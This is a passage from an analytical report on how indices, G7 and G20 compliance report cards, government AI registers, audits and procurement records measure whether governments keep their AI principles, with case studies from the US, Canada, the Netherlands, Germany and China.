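Still, CAIDP, unlike the Global Index, asks separately whether a country has endorsed the OECD's principles and whether it has implemented them. A researcher could list every country with a yes on the first question and a no on the second as a rough guide to where policy lags behind promises. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, on the 2025 edition, identified the pace of implementation and enforcement as the key remaining challenge.

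Rotenberg gave some countries generous credit. He listed Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the strengths that put the country in the top tier, although he noted that the bill had failed to pass Parliament. He also reported that 45 countries had signed or ratified the Council of Europe's treaty, more than twice the official number of signatories, probably because he counted the EU's signature for each of its 27 member states.

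CAIDP also helped draft that treaty and campaigned for countries to join it. Such campaigning is legitimate, but a metric that rewards governments for taking the scorer's advice partly measures how successfully the scorer lobbies. CAIDP recommends that Canada ratify the treaty, so it clearly knows the difference between signing and being bound, yet a country can satisfy the metric by endorsing the treaty.

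Comparisons over time also need care, because a country's rating can change when the metrics do. CAIDP started with 30 countries and has since changed its metrics, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). It added UNESCO's recommendation and a resolution on facial recognition for the 2022 coverage year, and a resolution on generative AI for 2023.

### Indices that use governments' own reports

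The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), published in February 2026, was designed to measure national AI capabilities and track how governments implement the OECD's Recommendation. It combines indicators from the organisation's AI policy observatory with some new ones. Governments supply much of the observatory's policy information, so the policy side of the index depends heavily on self-reporting. The index also tracks capability and implementation in one framework, although they are quite different, since a country with excellent laboratories may have done nothing to help a claimant contest a fraud score.

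The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) relies less on governments' accounts of themselves. It combines policy documents, evidence of governance practice, research output and exposure to AI risks, and sorts 40 countries into three tiers. It replaces missing data with estimates, a method called imputation. This is normal in composite indices, but it is risky when a government would like to hide the missing information, because the estimates are usually based on data from countries that were willing to report.

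In a UNESCO readiness assessment, a government works with UNESCO to find weaknesses in how well its laws, institutions and skills are prepared for AI. Officials know that nobody will rank them, so they have some reason to be frank. Others, however, have used participation as a score. CAIDP described the number of countries that had carried out an assessment as a sign of progress on UNESCO's recommendation, and Rotenberg spoke of countries implementing the recommendation through the assessments. But a government can complete an assessment without fixing the weaknesses it finds.

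### The G7 and G20 report cards

The Toronto group has graded G7 governments on their summit promises since 1996 and extended the method to the G20 in 2009. Its analysts, many of them students, work from public documents and media reports. They give each member one of three scores on each promise. As Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, explain, +1 means full compliance and 0 means partial compliance or work in progress. A member gets −1 if it did nothing or acted against the promise. The group then converts the average score S into a percentage P:

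P = 50 × (S + 1)

A score of −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. The percentage is easy to misread as the share of members that kept the promise, but an average of 50% could mean that every member went halfway or that half did everything and half did nothing.

The G20 Research Group counted 290 commitments in the New Delhi summit's declaration and assessed nine. It tries to choose commitments that reflect the breadth of the agenda, and it prefers those that analysts can measure and that members can make some progress on within a year. Members averaged 85% compliance across the nine, according to the group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*.

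In one of the nine commitments, the leaders said they would work together to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", so as to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gives the group's grades for this commitment from September 2023 to May 2024.

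The analysts split the promise into two actions, promoting cooperation and furthering discussions on governance, and treated the benefits and risks as its purpose. A member got +1 for doing both, 0 for only promoting cooperation, and −1 for doing neither. The bar for cooperation was low, since verbal affirmation, sharing information or taking part in an international organisation could count.

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus. The analysts repeatedly described agreeing to this resolution as "strong action" to promote cooperation. Every G20 country belongs to the UN and none blocked the text, so if agreeing counts as strong action, none of them could score below 0, or 50%, whatever else it did.

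Eighteen of the twenty members scored +1, and Argentina and Mexico scored 0, so the average is 18/20, or +0.90, which the formula converts to 95%.

China earned full marks for, among other things, talks with the United States, an AI governance initiative that Xi Jinping announced, and hosting a forum with African countries. Russia's record included consultations with China and a memorandum with Iran on AI ethics. Saudi Arabia ran workshops on AI ethics with the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council. These activities fit the wording of the promise, but none of them concerns how these governments use AI on their own people. The Global Index's experts documented four kinds of unacceptable use in China and one in Saudi Arabia during a partly overlapping period.

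Argentina's 0 is harder to explain. In October 2023 its ministries held a regional conference on AI that covered guidelines for regulating the technology across South America, which sounds like furthering discussions on international governance. The analyst decided that Argentina had not taken "strong action" on this part, although the written rule requires only that a member has taken action. The same analyst accepted Saudi Arabia's workshops. Even with a written and very lenient rubric, a score could depend on a word that isn't in it.

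In the same declaration, the leaders reaffirmed the G20's AI principles, which do cover fairness, transparency and accountability in the use of AI. Raina and Batra mention the reaffirmation as background. The analysts could have graded members on it, but they would have had to find out how twenty governments use AI, and the group relies on volunteers.

### Four G7 promises on AI

The G7's marks on AI are also high. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% since 2018, against 78% for G7 promises on all subjects. Kirton, who founded the Toronto project, concludes that what G7 leaders promise at their summits, "their governments then do back home". The 92% is the average of four assessments:

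| Summit | What the leaders promised | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | To promote retraining and workforce programmes for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | To continue exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | To aim to rally partners around an open, human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | To have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI | 100% |

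Only the Charlevoix promise required governments to run something at home, and it scored lowest. The others mostly required meetings. These four promises are also a small sample, since by Kirton's count G7 leaders made 57 commitments on AI from 2018 to 2024. The table supports the conclusion that G7 governments reliably hold the AI discussions they promise, which is much narrower than Kirton's conclusion.

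The latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), has the same limits. It assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada and found average compliance of 80%. Two of the 20 were about adopting AI, one in small businesses and one in energy systems, and each scored 88%.

The leaders had also promised in Kananaskis to speed up the use of AI in public services while respecting human rights and privacy and promoting transparency, fairness and accountability. This commitment was not among the 20, though it comes closer than any of the G7's other AI commitments to a promise about the government's own systems.

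### The case for grading promises as worded

It is fair for the Toronto group to grade governments on the promises their leaders made. It defines a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent". The agreed words are all that the members have in common, so an analyst who demanded more would be grading governments on what she wished they had promised. Russia never promised at New Delhi to stop using facial recognition against protesters, so marking it down for failing to stop would not measure compliance.

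The group also wants to compare results between members, summits and institutions, as Wu and Kaur explain, so its analysts must interpret the same words the same way every time. The latest rules for this are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). In the New Delhi assessment, the analysts used the 2020 version's definition of "promote", which includes renewing old efforts, so a member can comply without starting a new initiative.

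Another reason is that the group wants to learn why governments keep some promises and break others. According to *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, the group's researchers code each promise for features that may raise or lower compliance. If analysts graded a stricter promise than the one on paper, the researchers could not learn whether a feature of the wording affects compliance.

The scale does produce low marks when promises are hard to keep or contentious. For the 2024 Rio summit, Wu and Kaur gave the United States 27% and Russia 42% across 13 commitments, none of them specifically on AI. The G7's promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets scored 31%. The AI marks are high mainly because the AI promises were easy, although Argentina's case suggests that the grading is looser than the percentages imply.

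The marks don't show how easy a promise was to keep, though the group once had a way to address this. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, Juricevic (2000) scored promises on debt and trade for ambition as well as compliance, on a scale of up to five points. She asked, among other things, whether a promise changed the status quo, and gave "We will continue to…" as a typical sign that it did not. The Biarritz promise on AI begins with those four words. If its 100% mark appeared beside a low ambition score, few people would take it as evidence that governments had changed their behaviour.

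### Canada, the United States and China compared

The scorecards disagree most about countries whose diplomacy, laws and practice are inconsistent with one another. The table compares the Global Index and the CAIDP index, both from 2026, with the scores for the G20's AI commitment.

| | Canada | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index, overall score | 55.09 (25th) | 53.34 (27th) | 43.58 (42nd) |
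| Global Index, AI policy only | 46.33 | 51.08 | 50.90 |
| Global Index, categories of misuse | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| CAIDP tier (I is the best of five) | I | III | IV |
| G20 promise on AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Canada and the United States are less than two points apart on the Global Index but two tiers apart on CAIDP's index. CAIDP gives a lot of weight to international commitments, and Rotenberg attributes the American downgrade to the Trump administration's withdrawal from such commitments and its repeal of the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The Global Index gives no credit for international engagement, so a country loses no points for pulling back from it.

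CAIDP's ranking and the Global Index also treat the American states differently. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the United States in the middle of CAIDP's ranking. The Global Index's experts considered only national or federal frameworks. Timing also matters, because the Toronto analysts graded the United States on AI when Joe Biden was president, and the other two scorecards cover much of the period since.

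The most surprising result is that China scores higher than Canada on AI policy alone, because it has adopted more rules on the index's topics and the index gives more points for binding rules and broad coverage. Canada leads overall mainly because it scores 86.66 on background conditions to China's 48.51, and to a lesser extent because China's penalty is larger. The overall scores will therefore seem about right to a reader who thinks the rule of law is essential to responsible AI, but not to one who wants to compare only AI rules.

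CAIDP's metrics emphasize human rights, public participation and transparency, which puts China near the bottom. All three have the same G20 score because they all took part in international discussions about AI.

The Global Index's score for AI in public services is the most relevant to a government's own use of AI, though few people quote it. It covers staff training, disclosure and procurement, as well as civil society's role and background conditions such as access to public information. Canada scores 70.81, third in the world after France and Norway, while the United States scores 62.11 and China 31.29. Canada's score reflects federal rules on automated decisions and some evidence that officials act on them. A researcher would still need to read a Canadian benefits office's letters to find out whether it tells claimants why their payments stopped.

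## What do governments' own registers of AI systems show?

Nobody can ask a benefits office for its letters about a fraud model without knowing that the office has one. A register, or inventory, is a list in which a government discloses the AI systems it uses. A complete one would supply the figure that estimates of the gap usually lack, the total number of covered deployments. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, had found 69 active ones worldwide, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

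Few governments require their agencies to list their AI systems in a register. Of the 36 countries in an OECD survey, three reported a mandatory register and ten a voluntary one, as Das and Guha (2026) note in their paper *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*.

### What an American entry contains

The United States has the largest register and unusually detailed rules for it. An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later wrote this requirement into law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers every federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

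An agency must file one entry for each "use case", meaning a particular purpose for which it uses AI. This applies to systems it built or bought, whether they are in development, on trial, in use or newly retired, so a researcher who wants only systems in use has to filter the list first. An ordinary entry gives the system's name, the problem it addresses, its outputs, its supplier and its data, and whether it involves personal information.

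The agency answers nine more questions about each deployed use it judges to be "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The questions include whether the agency tested the system before use, assessed its impact, trained its operators and set up an appeal process.

Agencies can omit basic and applied research, with some exceptions, and AI in national security systems from their registers. An agency that uses AI for any of twenty common office tasks, such as summarising reports or drafting documents, only has to certify that it does so. An earlier version, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), also required metrics on uses that did not need their own entries, but the 2025 list of required actions does not.

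An agency may also keep an entry off its public list if publishing it would conflict with the law, for instance under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB forbids withholding information for other reasons, such as hiding lawbreaking or avoiding embarrassment. These rules are good on paper, but the agency itself makes the first judgement about what they allow.

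If a federal agency ran the welfare-fraud model, it would have to list the model, but it might not have to answer the question on appeals. The agency could argue that an investigator stops the payments, so the score is not a principal basis for the decision.

FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that the Department of Homeland Security decided ELITE, a lead-generating tool from the data company Palantir, was not high-impact because it outputs only "normalized address data". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process.

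### Did the agencies file?

In 2023, Stanford researchers found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not yet published the AI inventories the order required, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026).

A later assessment was more favourable, though it covered different duties. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) used public information up to October 2024 to check whether 266 agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans for complying with OMB's rules. Among the large agencies, 86% had published a plan or a statement about their AI use, but only 12% of the agencies covered by a 2019 order had published the plans it required.

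The two percentages describe different documents and different groups of agencies, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement. Plans are also a form of implementation, but they don't show whether an agency keeps a good inventory. Nearly half of the plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 14 mentioned safeguards for generative AI and nine described how these worked.

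Some agencies were still very late. The Small Business Administration posted its first list of AI use cases two months after the January 2026 deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

### What changed between the American inventories

OMB's combined files contain 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The 2025 count is 69% higher than the 2024 count, but Government Executive (2026) reported 105% growth because it used a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

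Neither percentage measures the growth of government AI, because agencies changed what they reported. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase since 2024. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now reporting research projects it had previously left out. Agencies also moved common commercial tools off the main list, which lowered the count.

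Das, Vashistha and colleagues followed individual systems through the three releases. The 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems, so the researchers matched entries by title and description, had software propose further pairs, and checked the likely ones by hand. They linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025, and compared answers only where the rules required one in both years.

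In 2024, agencies labelled 272 of the linked uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later, OMB had renamed this category "high-impact", and 44 of the 272 were no longer in it, so agencies no longer had to answer the questions on impact assessments and appeals for them. Agencies moved 16 of the 44 into a new category for uses that they presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, for which they must give a written reason. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

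The written reasons were often formulaic. All 32 Justice Department entries in the new category used the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition. Some of the 44 changes may be justified, since the criteria changed as well as the label, but readers of the inventory cannot tell which.

Some answers from 2024 were also missing in 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs' 2024 entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score model listed the health data behind the score and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In the 2025 file, the department left the questions on data, demographic variables and personal information blank.

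Across four questions that agencies had to answer in both years, this one department accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared, and the Justice Department accounted for 89% of those that newly appeared. The inventory's apparent gains and losses in openness therefore mostly reflect how two departments filled in a form. Some answers were also blank because Veterans Affairs completed most of its risk answers after an April 2026 deadline.

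The most troubling case is the Hurricane Score, which Homeland Security used in supervising immigrants. In 2024 the department reported that people could contest the outcome through an established process. In 2025 it reported, without explaining the change, that the law did not allow an appeal. If tested against the OECD's clause on challenging an output, the system would probably have passed based on the 2024 entry but would have failed based on the 2025 entry, even if nothing had changed for the people it scored.

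### Registers in other countries

The registers of five countries differ so much that their sizes are almost useless for judging how much AI each government uses. The Dutch, British and American figures come from Das and Guha's 2026 comparison.

| Register | Entries | Whose systems |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2025) | 3,611 | Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | Public bodies, including municipalities |
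| Canada (November 2025) | 409 | 42 federal organisations |
| Germany's MaKI (May 2026) | 320 | Public administration, by choice |
| United Kingdom | 133 | Mainly central government, whose departments have had to file since 2024 |

The Dutch register is more than eleven times the size of the British one, partly because it includes local government and simpler software. About 91% of the Dutch systems are in operation, compared with 39% in Canada and 36% in Germany.

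Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and international collections covering 72 countries. They reduced the formats to a common set of 23 fields, such as the system's name, its legal basis and its risks. Every format had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation. Only the Dutch and American formats had a field for risks, and only the American one had a field for appeals.

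The count for appeals looks too low. Britain's published template has headings for both appeals and risks, so the count may be based on a shorter version of the British data. A Dutch city's register also describes complaints procedures. Still, the broader finding is probably right that registers describe the technology far more often than they explain how people can challenge it.

They also found that registers with more fields were not necessarily more complete. The American format had 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies had filled in an average of 55% of the answers. Argentina's had five fields, all of them complete. Ranking registers by completeness would put Argentina above the United States, although the American entries hold far more information.

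### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and coded them with a framework that covers the technology, the organisation around it and the judgement of the staff who use it. They found that 86% of the systems were for government employees rather than the public, and that 24% of the entries did not specify the data involved.

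Departments described efficiency and technical capabilities but seldom covered training, uncertainty or how officers use a system's output. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the list. Its entry includes almost nothing about what an officer does with a flag.

The researchers call these omissions "bureaucratic silences". The phrase may suggest more intent than the evidence supports, because the register has no fields for training or officers' discretion, and departments mostly filled in the fields it does have. The researchers did not measure how often independent coders agreed, but the counts of systems and organisations don't depend on the coding.

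They also noted that Chinook, a program Canada's immigration department uses to process visa applications, does not appear in the register under that name. The department has long maintained that Chinook does not use AI, which could explain why it is missing, but that would not help an applicant who wants to know how officers handled her file. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register, though some of the others may have nothing to list.

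### Germany's voluntary lists and a Dutch welfare tool

Germany has no national register like the Dutch one. Peljto and colleagues audited the two nearest equivalents against a checklist they drew from a 2025 proposal by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They marked each item as met, partly met, not met or impossible to check from outside.

One of the two, Plattform Lernende Systeme, mostly showcases research and industry, so its poor marks as a register of government AI mean little. The other, MaKI, is a "marketplace" where public bodies share their AI projects. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty in every entry the researchers analysed.

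MaKI also lists nothing from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police. The researchers cite reports of AI in law enforcement, but their example concerns one German state's police, so it does not show that the federal forces have a system to list. As long as filing is voluntary, outsiders cannot tell whether an unlisted agency has no AI or has chosen not to report it.

A welfare claimant may learn very little from even a well-completed entry. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and helps caseworkers decide claims. The entry was good by international standards. It included the program's high-risk rating, the laws behind it, an explanation of the caseworker's role and a statement that the city had carried out privacy and fundamental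 rights assessments.

The researchers then asked eight people from city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how the program fitted into the city's decisions. The group identified hazards that the entry alone did not reveal, including wrongly denied benefits and people being unable to contest a mistake. The study does not show that these failures had happened. Still, a researcher who scored the city from its entry would have credited it with a complaints procedure without knowing whether it worked.

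### How a truthful register can mislead

A register can give a badly wrong measure of the gap even when every entry is true. Suppose a government runs 200 AI systems and 80 of them breach a principle, a gap of 40%. Its agencies disclose 20% of the breaching systems and 60% of the others, so the register contains 16 breaching systems and 72 others. A researcher who correctly tests all 88 entries will report a gap of 16/88, or 18%.

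The same calculation works for any register:

observed gap = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the true gap, a is the share of breaching systems that appear in the register, and b is the share of other systems that appear. If a and b are equal, they cancel out and the observed gap equals the true one, apart from sampling error. A register that listed a random tenth of a government's systems would be more useful for measuring the gap than one that listed half of them selectively.

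Correcting the figure requires only the ratio of b to a, which is 3 in the example. The register has 16 breaching systems and 72 others. Multiplying the 16 by 3 gives 48 breaching systems to 72 others, or 40%, which is the true gap. A guessed ratio of 2 would have given an estimate of 31%, and a ratio of 5 would have given 53%. The researcher cannot tell from the 88 entries which ratio is right.

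This also gives governments an incentive not to disclose breaches. If the government raised its disclosure of breaching systems to 40%, the register would contain 32 breaches in 104 entries. The observed gap would rise from 18% to 31%, although no system had become worse.

Nobody seems to have measured a and b for a real register, but sensitive systems appear more likely to be missing. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal tasks and left out welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI will put systems for policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public. This evidence suggests the direction of the error but not its size, because a sensitive system does not necessarily breach a principle.

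Definitions can also keep systems off a register. Peljto and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines give logistic regression, a common statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, as an example of something that is not AI. An agency whose fraud model used that method might have a defensible reason to leave it off a list of AI systems.

### What auditors can check

National audit offices are the most promising check on a register because they can often demand internal files that a researcher or journalist would never see. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American executive branch for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

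An outsider could hardly have caught some of the errors. When GAO reviewed Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity, officials said that one of the two systems on the department's list was not AI. The department's guidance now calls for an official to review entries for completeness and accuracy. Auditors can also look beyond the register. GAO selected 12 agencies for a study of generative AI but reviewed only 11 inventories, because the Defense Department does not have to file one.

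The widest recent effort is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the association of Europe's national audit offices. Israel's State Comptroller led the project, joined by the audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the offices worked through more than 92 shared questions on nine topics, including budgets, regulation, security and staffing.

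Every country reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All of them lacked AI experts. Many reported that AI projects had raised productivity, but governments did not consistently monitor the results, and their targets were mostly about efficiency. The auditors concluded that governments often commit to ethics in principle but do not consistently test whether the commitment is kept.

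This audit assessed preparedness, so its findings mostly concern implementation. The offices did not test a sample of deployments against the OECD's principles, and some could not get answers to every question. The consolidated report reproduces national reports from only six of the twelve countries.

An audit office could still measure the ratio that can't be calculated from a register. It would draw a random sample of systems from an agency's internal records rather than the register, test each system against the rubric, and check whether the agency had disclosed it. In the invented example, a random sample of 50 would contain about 20 breaching systems, with about four on the register, and 30 others, with about 18 on the register. The disclosure rates would therefore be about 20% and 60%. The sample would also give a direct estimate of the gap, and the office could publish these totals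 without naming any secret system.

### Do registers change what officials do?

The best evidence that keeping a register influences civil servants comes from the Netherlands, where Esther Nieuwenhuizen studied registers in 2024. Peljto and colleagues report that she found what she called a disciplining effect, in which filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Other researchers found something similar in six case studies at Dutch public organisations.

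American agencies have also acted when a deadline approached, although the inventory was not the only pressure on them. OMB gave them until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some agencies had met the requirements and a handful were still working on them. Homeland Security updated its inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of its risk sections, changed the reported status of some systems and retired four uses, including the Hurricane Score.

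Without an inventory, outsiders would have had trouble noticing any of this. But agencies had to comply or stop because of OMB's policy, so the inventory was not solely responsible for the results. Some agencies also met the deadline by removing the high-impact label from systems that may not have changed.

Critics think registers mainly make governments look accountable. Cath and Jansen warn of "ethics theater", in which visible but hollow measures give a false sense of oversight. The body that writes an entry is usually the one that runs the system, and nobody has to verify what it writes. Nieuwenhuizen's own findings support part of this criticism. Dutch watchdogs told her that the entries were of limited use to them. She also found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors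 could not work out whom the city's register was meant to inform.

The two sides are mostly describing different people, since an official can learn something from writing an entry that is useless to the claimant who reads it. As evidence of the gap between principles and practice, an entry is therefore about as useful as any other statement an agency makes about itself. It is a good starting point for a freedom-of-information request, but a poor basis for judging whether the agency follows its principles.

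The claim that registers improve conduct is harder to assess because the Dutch evidence rests largely on officials' accounts of their own work. A researcher could apply the same test to welfare letters from municipalities that filed entries and from those that did not. Municipalities that volunteered may already have been more careful, so the researcher would also need letters from before the register opened in December 2022.

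## What can procurement records show?

A government can leave an AI system off its register, but it usually still has to pay for the system. Most governments publish some record of what they buy, partly so that companies can compete for the work. A tender invites companies to bid, and an award notice names the supplier that won the contract. Researchers can use these records to find systems that the buyer has never announced. The records matter most for countries such as China, which publishes nothing like the American inventory of federal AI.

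### How researchers build a dataset

The researcher collects procurement notices, selects those that involve AI, checks some by hand, identifies the buyer and supplier, and classifies each purchase by purpose. Each step can introduce errors, and a study of the Chinese military gives an idea of how large they are.

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published between late March and early December 2020. All three worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has produced most of the public research of this kind. One purchase can produce several notices, such as an inquiry, a tender, a correction and an award, so they based their count on the 18,354 public contract awards.

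They searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning", and found 523 contracts. Then they read the names and descriptions and removed 180. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, had matched military education as well as machine learning. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards.

The hand check removed false matches, but it covered only contracts that the keywords had found, so it could not recover AI purchases with generic names. A researcher can estimate how many are missing by reading a random sample of the awards rejected by the keyword search. If 5 of 500 involved AI, the same rate across all 17,831 rejected awards would mean about 178 missed contracts, which would raise the count by half.

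It is easier to identify buyers and suppliers, though still not simple. The notices named the supplier in 331 of the 343 cases, the end user in 232 and the price in 205. The PLA's five main service branches awarded only 188 of the contracts. Defence companies, academies and other bodies awarded the rest, so the buyers vary widely, from a navy unit buying underwater drones to a rocket manufacturer buying inspection software.

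The purpose of each contract was the hardest thing to code. Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the contracts into seven uses, including 121 for autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. They then had an AI research assistant label the same contracts, and its labels matched theirs half the time. After one of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, agreement rose to 62%. This is a weaker check than having two people code the contracts separately, so the breakdown by purpose is approximate.

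They also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They got this figure by applying AI's 1.9% share of the number of contracts to the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion. They call the estimate a floor because the most expensive projects are probably secret, but the true figure could be lower if AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment contract. The contracts with a published price total only about $49 million.

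### Awards and requests from 2023 and 2024

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They classified each notice twice, once by words in its title and once with a small OpenAI language model that applied a written definition of AI. They accepted matching results, and a person decided the rest.

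This saves a lot of reading, but nobody reviews a case that both methods get wrong in the same way. Both were broad here. The title words included "software", "server" and "data", and the definition covered anything that "may involve" AI systems, hardware that might support them, and data processing, so an ordinary server could pass both tests. McFaul and colleagues checked a subset by hand and were satisfied, but they give no error rate.

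McFaul and colleagues were mainly interested in suppliers, which award notices record well. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. Of the 338 that had won two or more, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. They accept that many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% (the study gives it as 16%). The 2024 count can't be compared with the 343 contracts from eight months of 2020 to measure growth in the PLA's AI purchases, because the 2020 study used a much narrower search and many of its buyers were defence companies.

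Award notices contain little about what a system should do. Requests for proposals contain more, since a company can't bid without knowing what the buyer wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, gathered more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model, read a large subset, and checked the translations against the Chinese.

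Some PLA requests were very specific. One buyer wanted a system that could replace faces in video and draw on a "fake sample library" in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Others wanted software to recognise people by their walk, recover deleted data from phones, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published these details to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry.

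Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues say they don't know which requests led to a working system. The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards don't give a success rate either, because one project may produce several requests and the PLA does not publish every award.

### Which Chinese promises apply to these purchases?

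Few of the texts that China has endorsed apply to its military. It did not join the American-led declaration on military AI. The closest match is a position paper it submitted to United Nations talks on conventional weapons in December 2021, which urges states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

The request for control of 80 aircraft is relevant to that paper, but it doesn't show whether a person would have to approve each strike. CSET reported in 2021 that some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while laboratories linked to the military were researching target recognition and fire control that such weapons might use. This is evidence of disagreement inside the military, not of a broken promise, and it is a reason to watch later contracts.

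Probasco and colleagues make a similar comparison for space, contrasting China's statement that it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space" with PLA requests for algorithms that determine a satellite's orbit and orientation. Such algorithms would help someone attack a satellite, but also help someone avoid hitting one. Probasco and colleagues point out that the requests were short and that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. The comparison shows that the PLA is interested in a capability that fits badly with the statement.

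Procurement records are better at revealing breaches of a ban than breaches of a promise of safeguards. If a government has rejected a use of AI, a tender for exactly that use is strong evidence that some part of the government intends to go ahead. A contract will seldom show whether a government has kept a promise of human oversight or a right of appeal, since the buyer may arrange these separately. The clearest ban China has accepted is in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which rejects AI for mass surveillance and is more relevant to the police than to the army.

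### Police purchases and local unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used Chinese contract records to study why police forces buy facial recognition. They started with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, from a database that China's finance ministry maintains. They then listed 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition and looked for contracts those firms had won, rather than searching for AI terms. Police and other security bodies had issued 28,023 of those contracts.

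The method finds purchases that a keyword search would probably miss. For example, in August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-east China, signed a contract to "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system". The contract specified a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province. But the list of companies includes camera makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may be for ordinary equipment.

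For unrest, the economists used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports by software. It contained 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then estimated, for each prefecture (the level of government below the province) and each quarter:

AI purchasesᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β × unrestᵢ,ₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + controls + error

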